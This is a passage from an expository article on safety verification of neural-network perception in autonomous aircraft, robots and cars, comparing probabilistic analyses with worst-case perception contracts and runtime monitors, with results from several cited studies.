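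The monitor can work without direct access to the aircraft's position because the aircraft model is deterministic and the start is known, so the past commands determine the true position. The size of the generated assumption is consistent with this explanation. The 101 position bands and three headings give 303 combinations, of which the aircraft can reach all but two, and the assumption has 301 states.

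In the model, the monitor aborts exactly those runs in which an unmonitored aircraft would have broken a requirement. This has two consequences that the paper does not discuss. The probability of an abort equals the probability of failure without the monitor, so the monitor doesn't make these runs rarer. It does make them safe, provided that aborting is safe.

The other consequence is that the guarantee depends entirely on the aircraft model. A network that always reports "centre, straight" satisfies the assumption, even with the camera covered, because the modelled aircraft then keeps rolling straight ahead. A real aircraft would drift, and the monitor would not detect it. Including wind in the model would fix this, but a monitor that receives only estimates would then have to reject many more sequences.

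The method scaled well in the tests. In the version with 303 possible outputs, the controller and aircraft together have 92,709 states, and generating the assumption took 82 seconds.

### Two analyses of the same aircraft

The same group also did the probabilistic TaxiNet analysis with confidence intervals. Pasareanu presents the two analyses in one set of slides as "average-case" and "worst-case".

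| | Probabilistic analysis | Worst-case analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed about the network | It errs at the rates measured on 11,108 images | Nothing: any estimate may occur at any step |
| Assumed about the aircraft | The discrete model is right | The discrete model is right |
| Computed | The probability of breaking each requirement | All sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe |
| Told the designer | How often the system would fail, and how much a guard helps | Which errors are harmful, and when to abort |
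| Main weakness | Real images may differ from the test images | The network may break the assumption often |

Before either analysis, a designer can check the system assuming perfect perception. TaxiNet's controller passes this check, so any later failure must come from wrong estimates.

The worst-case analysis identifies the harmful errors without any images, but it can't establish how often TaxiNet makes them. The probabilistic analysis gives a failure rate, but it covers only the errors that appear in the test set. Calculating the abort probability combines the two analyses, as in the three-frame example.

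### Perception contracts

The assumptions for TaxiNet concern a few discrete classes. Many perception systems instead estimate continuous quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle. For such systems, Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed perception contracts, which bound the estimation error that the controller can tolerate.

A perception contract assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

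- Conformance: in every environment considered, the estimate for state x lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system stays safe whichever estimates in M(x) the controller receives.

Suppose a robot moves forward 1 metre whenever it estimates that a wall is more than 2 metres away. It hits the wall only if it moves when the true distance is 1 metre or less. So the estimate must not exceed 2 metres when the robot is within 1 metre of the wall, but it can be wrong by any amount farther away. An engineer could instead require an error of at most 1 metre everywhere. That contract is simpler and still correct, but it would reject some safe perception systems.

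If both correctness and conformance hold, the real system is safe. Standard verification tools can prove correctness because it concerns the controller and the physics. The researchers rely on tests for conformance, which concerns the neural network.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) fitted a line to a perception network's typical estimates and then allowed the largest error around it that kept the system safe. For a lane-keeping car and a robot that follows rows of corn, they measured how many of the network's estimates fell within these limits. More than 90 per cent did under favourable conditions, but fewer did under other conditions. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) later developed algorithms that synthesise such contracts.

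In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) also search for the environments in which a contract works. Their main example is an aircraft that uses a camera to land. It starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and must stay within a corridor that narrows on the way down. If it leaves the corridor, it must break off the landing, which the researchers describe as expensive.

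The algorithm samples images under different light and fits a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates. It then computes every position the aircraft could reach if its estimates stayed within the contract. If any of these positions are outside the corridor, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and tries again. It stops when it has a proof or finds starting positions from which the landing fails. The researchers also applied it to a drone that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and light.

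| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Estimates within the contract, sampled data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates within the contract, simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The accepted conditions showed that the landing system worked poorly in dim light, as expected, but also, less predictably, in normal light when the sun stood at certain angles, because glare hid the runway markings. Moderately dim light caused no trouble at the same sun angles. In a second set of starting positions, the algorithm found a group from which all 30 simulated landings failed.

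The absolute guarantee holds only if every estimate lies within the contract. In the 30 simulated landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates lay outside it, an average of 14 per landing, so the proof does not explain why these landings succeeded. The evidence for their safety comes from the simulation, and 30 successes in 30 runs show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than one landing in ten fails.

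Requiring full conformance would not necessarily help, because a contract that contains even the worst estimates may be so loose that the computed positions leave the corridor. The researchers chose a 70 per cent target for the drone because its perception was very sensitive. They note that the measured conformance applies only if the images in use come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues make the related criticism that the group's earlier work gives only an empirical measure of how close the real network is to the contract.

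*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from staying within safe limits to stability, meaning the system returns to its intended course after a disturbance.

### Using a perception contract while driving

A robot can't check a perception contract directly, because it doesn't know its true state. It can instead use the contract to work out which true states fit its current estimate. If its error is at most 1 metre and it estimates 5 metres to a wall, the true distance is between 4 and 6 metres, so a cautious controller acts as if it were 4 metres.

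In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), Miao, Darir and Mitra tried this on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle in front. They collected 45 scenarios in which perception errors led to a safety violation. With the correction, the car stayed safe in 33 of them (73 per cent) and took on average 2.8 per cent longer to finish. A similar method in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) let a quadcopter land safely despite large perception errors.

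The researchers suggest that the other 12 scenarios failed because the reversed contract's list of states did not always include the true one. They had trained a neural network to produce this list, so nothing guaranteed that it was complete. A recovery rate of 73 per cent is useful for a driver-assistance system, but it is a measured share of runs and not an absolute guarantee.

### Contracts in a driving simulator

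In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta applied contracts without probabilities to a whole driving system. They used InterFuser, an existing AI driver, in the CARLA driving simulator. The car drives in the middle lane of a three-lane highway while two other cars accelerate, brake and change lanes around it.

The researchers wrote a contract for each part by hand:

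- Perception places other cars in the right lane and within 2 metres of their true position.
- Control brakes whenever the estimates indicate danger.
- The environment obeys the laws of braking, and other cars do not cut in so closely that a safe situation suddenly becomes unsafe.

The car is in danger if the gap to the nearest car ahead is no more than its braking distance plus 1 metre. At the study's braking rate, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10.9 metres to stop, so it is in danger when the gap is 11.9 metres or less.

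The contract tool OCRA proved in a few seconds that these contracts together refine the system's contract, which is that the car never hits a vehicle in front. The researchers then monitored every contract in simulation. They generated 144 traffic scenarios and ran each in two kinds of weather, for a total of 288 runs.

| Contract | Runs that violated it, of 288 | Crashes with a violation during the final danger, of 62 |
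|---|---|---|
| No crash | 62 | 62 |
| Other cars leave enough room | 146 | 0 |
| Car brakes when in danger | 151 | 57 |
| Perception | 169 | 58 |
| Control | 127 | 52 |

The last column counts only violations between the start of continuous danger and the crash. Perception and control both failed in 51 of the crashes. Goyal and colleagues then split the control contract in two. In 49 crashes the planner failed to recognise a danger that was visible in the perception output, and in 44 the car did not brake although the planner had recognised a danger. Unlike a count of crashes, these figures can help a developer decide where to look for faults.

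The monitoring also found at least 107 runs that violated the perception contract but ended safely. A team that looked only at crashes would have missed these violations. But the number also reflects how strict an absolute contract is, since a single bad estimate in a run of 30 seconds or more counts as a violation.

Violations are not necessarily causes, however. The study calls a crash avoidable if, at some moment during the final danger, the car still had room to stop. Only one of the 62 crashes was avoidable by this test. In the others, another car had probably cut in so closely that even perfect perception and control might not have helped. (The test ignores the forward motion of the car ahead, so it may underestimate how many crashes were avoidable.)

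The zero in the table does not support the study's conclusion that its assumptions about the environment are right. The rule against cutting in applies only while the car is not yet in danger, so other cars cannot break it during the final danger. Over whole runs, they broke it in 146 of 288 cases, so the proof that the car never crashes, though valid, does not apply to about half of the simulated traffic.

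The contracts that the researchers monitored also differ from those that OCRA proved. InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 metres, so the monitors ignore cars farther away than that. By the study's formula, a car travelling faster than about 49 km/h needs more than 20 metres to stop. Three of the crashes occurred even though perception and control met their contracts. The researchers traced these to the simulator's crash sensor, which had counted collisions that began when another car hit the AI driver's car from behind.

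The researchers chose the scenarios to cover many different situations, not to match how often each occurs, so the numbers in the table are not probabilities for real traffic.

### What averages can hide

Supporters of absolute guarantees object that a high average can hide a group of cases where the system always fails. Suppose a detector recognises everyone except people pushing bicycles, who make up one pedestrian in a thousand. Its detection rate is 99.9 per cent, but the car never stops for those people. An absolute analysis includes these failures because it covers every error the assumption allows.

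Pasareanu suggests stratified sampling, in which testers examine rare groups separately and collect enough examples of each. This works for groups that somebody has thought of, such as people with bicycles, but it doesn't help with unlisted groups, which may be the most dangerous.

An average error rate describes images that arrive by chance, so it is less useful against an attacker, who looks for an image that fools the network, however rare such images are. Pasareanu's slides propose a run-time guard that accepts an image only if a certifier can prove that small changes would not alter the network's output. This proof does not cover larger changes, such as a sticker on a road sign, and a stricter guard rejects more harmless images.

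The test data may also fail to represent the real world. The reply in the slides is that the system should be safe "at least in this average case". That is a good reason to run the probabilistic analysis, since a system that often fails under ordinary conditions isn't ready for use, but not a reason to trust a system that passes.

### What assumptions can hide

The main objection to absolute guarantees is that they move the uncertainty into the assumption. No one could prove TaxiNet's assumption, the landing system broke its contract 14 times per landing, and the simulated traffic broke the no-cut-in rule about half the time. Peper and colleagues argue that rigid assumptions, such as a fixed bound on the error, make a guarantee less useful in a new environment.

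Researchers often don't state the assumption. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems. Only 8.5 per cent of the labels they assigned were for assumptions about sensing and perception, compared with 53.8 per cent for assumptions about models. Safety was the most common guarantee, but few of the papers that claimed it specified how good perception had to be. The same criticism applies to probabilistic work, since "the test images are representative" is also an assumption.

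A single run can refute an explicit assumption, but not the claim that a car stops with probability 0.972. A monitor can sometimes detect the violated assumption in time to act, which is more useful when the system has a safe fallback. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop. A car in the fast lane or an aircraft about to land has no equally easy fallback, so its designers also need to know the probability that the monitor will intervene.

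For a camera-based system, the absolute proof is most convincing for the controller, because engineers can model its code and physics. The claim about the network has to rest on tests, whichever method the team uses.

The same dispute exists about AI systems in general. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI supply a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that such proofs concern the model rather than the physical world, and that adequate models of the world are far out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven bound on the probability of harm in place of an absolute guarantee, but that bound too holds only if the model is right. The TaxiNet model covers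 one aircraft and a strip of tarmac, and it still leaves out the wind. A model of everything a general-purpose AI might affect would be far harder to write and check.

### Worst-case probabilities

A Markov decision process allows an analysis between the two extremes, because the modeller can assign probabilities to measured events and assume the worst case for the rest. The interval models in the previous section work this way.

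For the three-frame car, suppose an attacker can blind the camera in one frame of their choice, while the detector recognises the pedestrian with probability 0.9 in each of the others. The car now stops only if the detector recognises the pedestrian in both of the other frames, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The attacker can't lower this probability by waiting for the result of the first frame, because if the detector succeeds there, the car still needs one more recognition from the single remaining frame that the attacker will leave alone.

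| What the analysis allows | Guaranteed probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| Chance errors only | 0.972 |
| Chance errors and one blinded frame | 0.81 |
| Chance errors and two blinded frames | 0 |
| Any errors at all | 0 |

This kind of analysis suits a system in which only some uncertainties have reliable statistics. With enough data, the team can assign a rate to ordinary detection errors, while leaving attacks and the behaviour of other drivers without assigned probabilities. The engineer still has to limit what attackers and other drivers can do. If the limit allows two blinded frames, the guarantee is as uninformative as that of the unrestricted absolute analysis, and the engineer cannot determine from test data how many frames an attacker will manage to blind.
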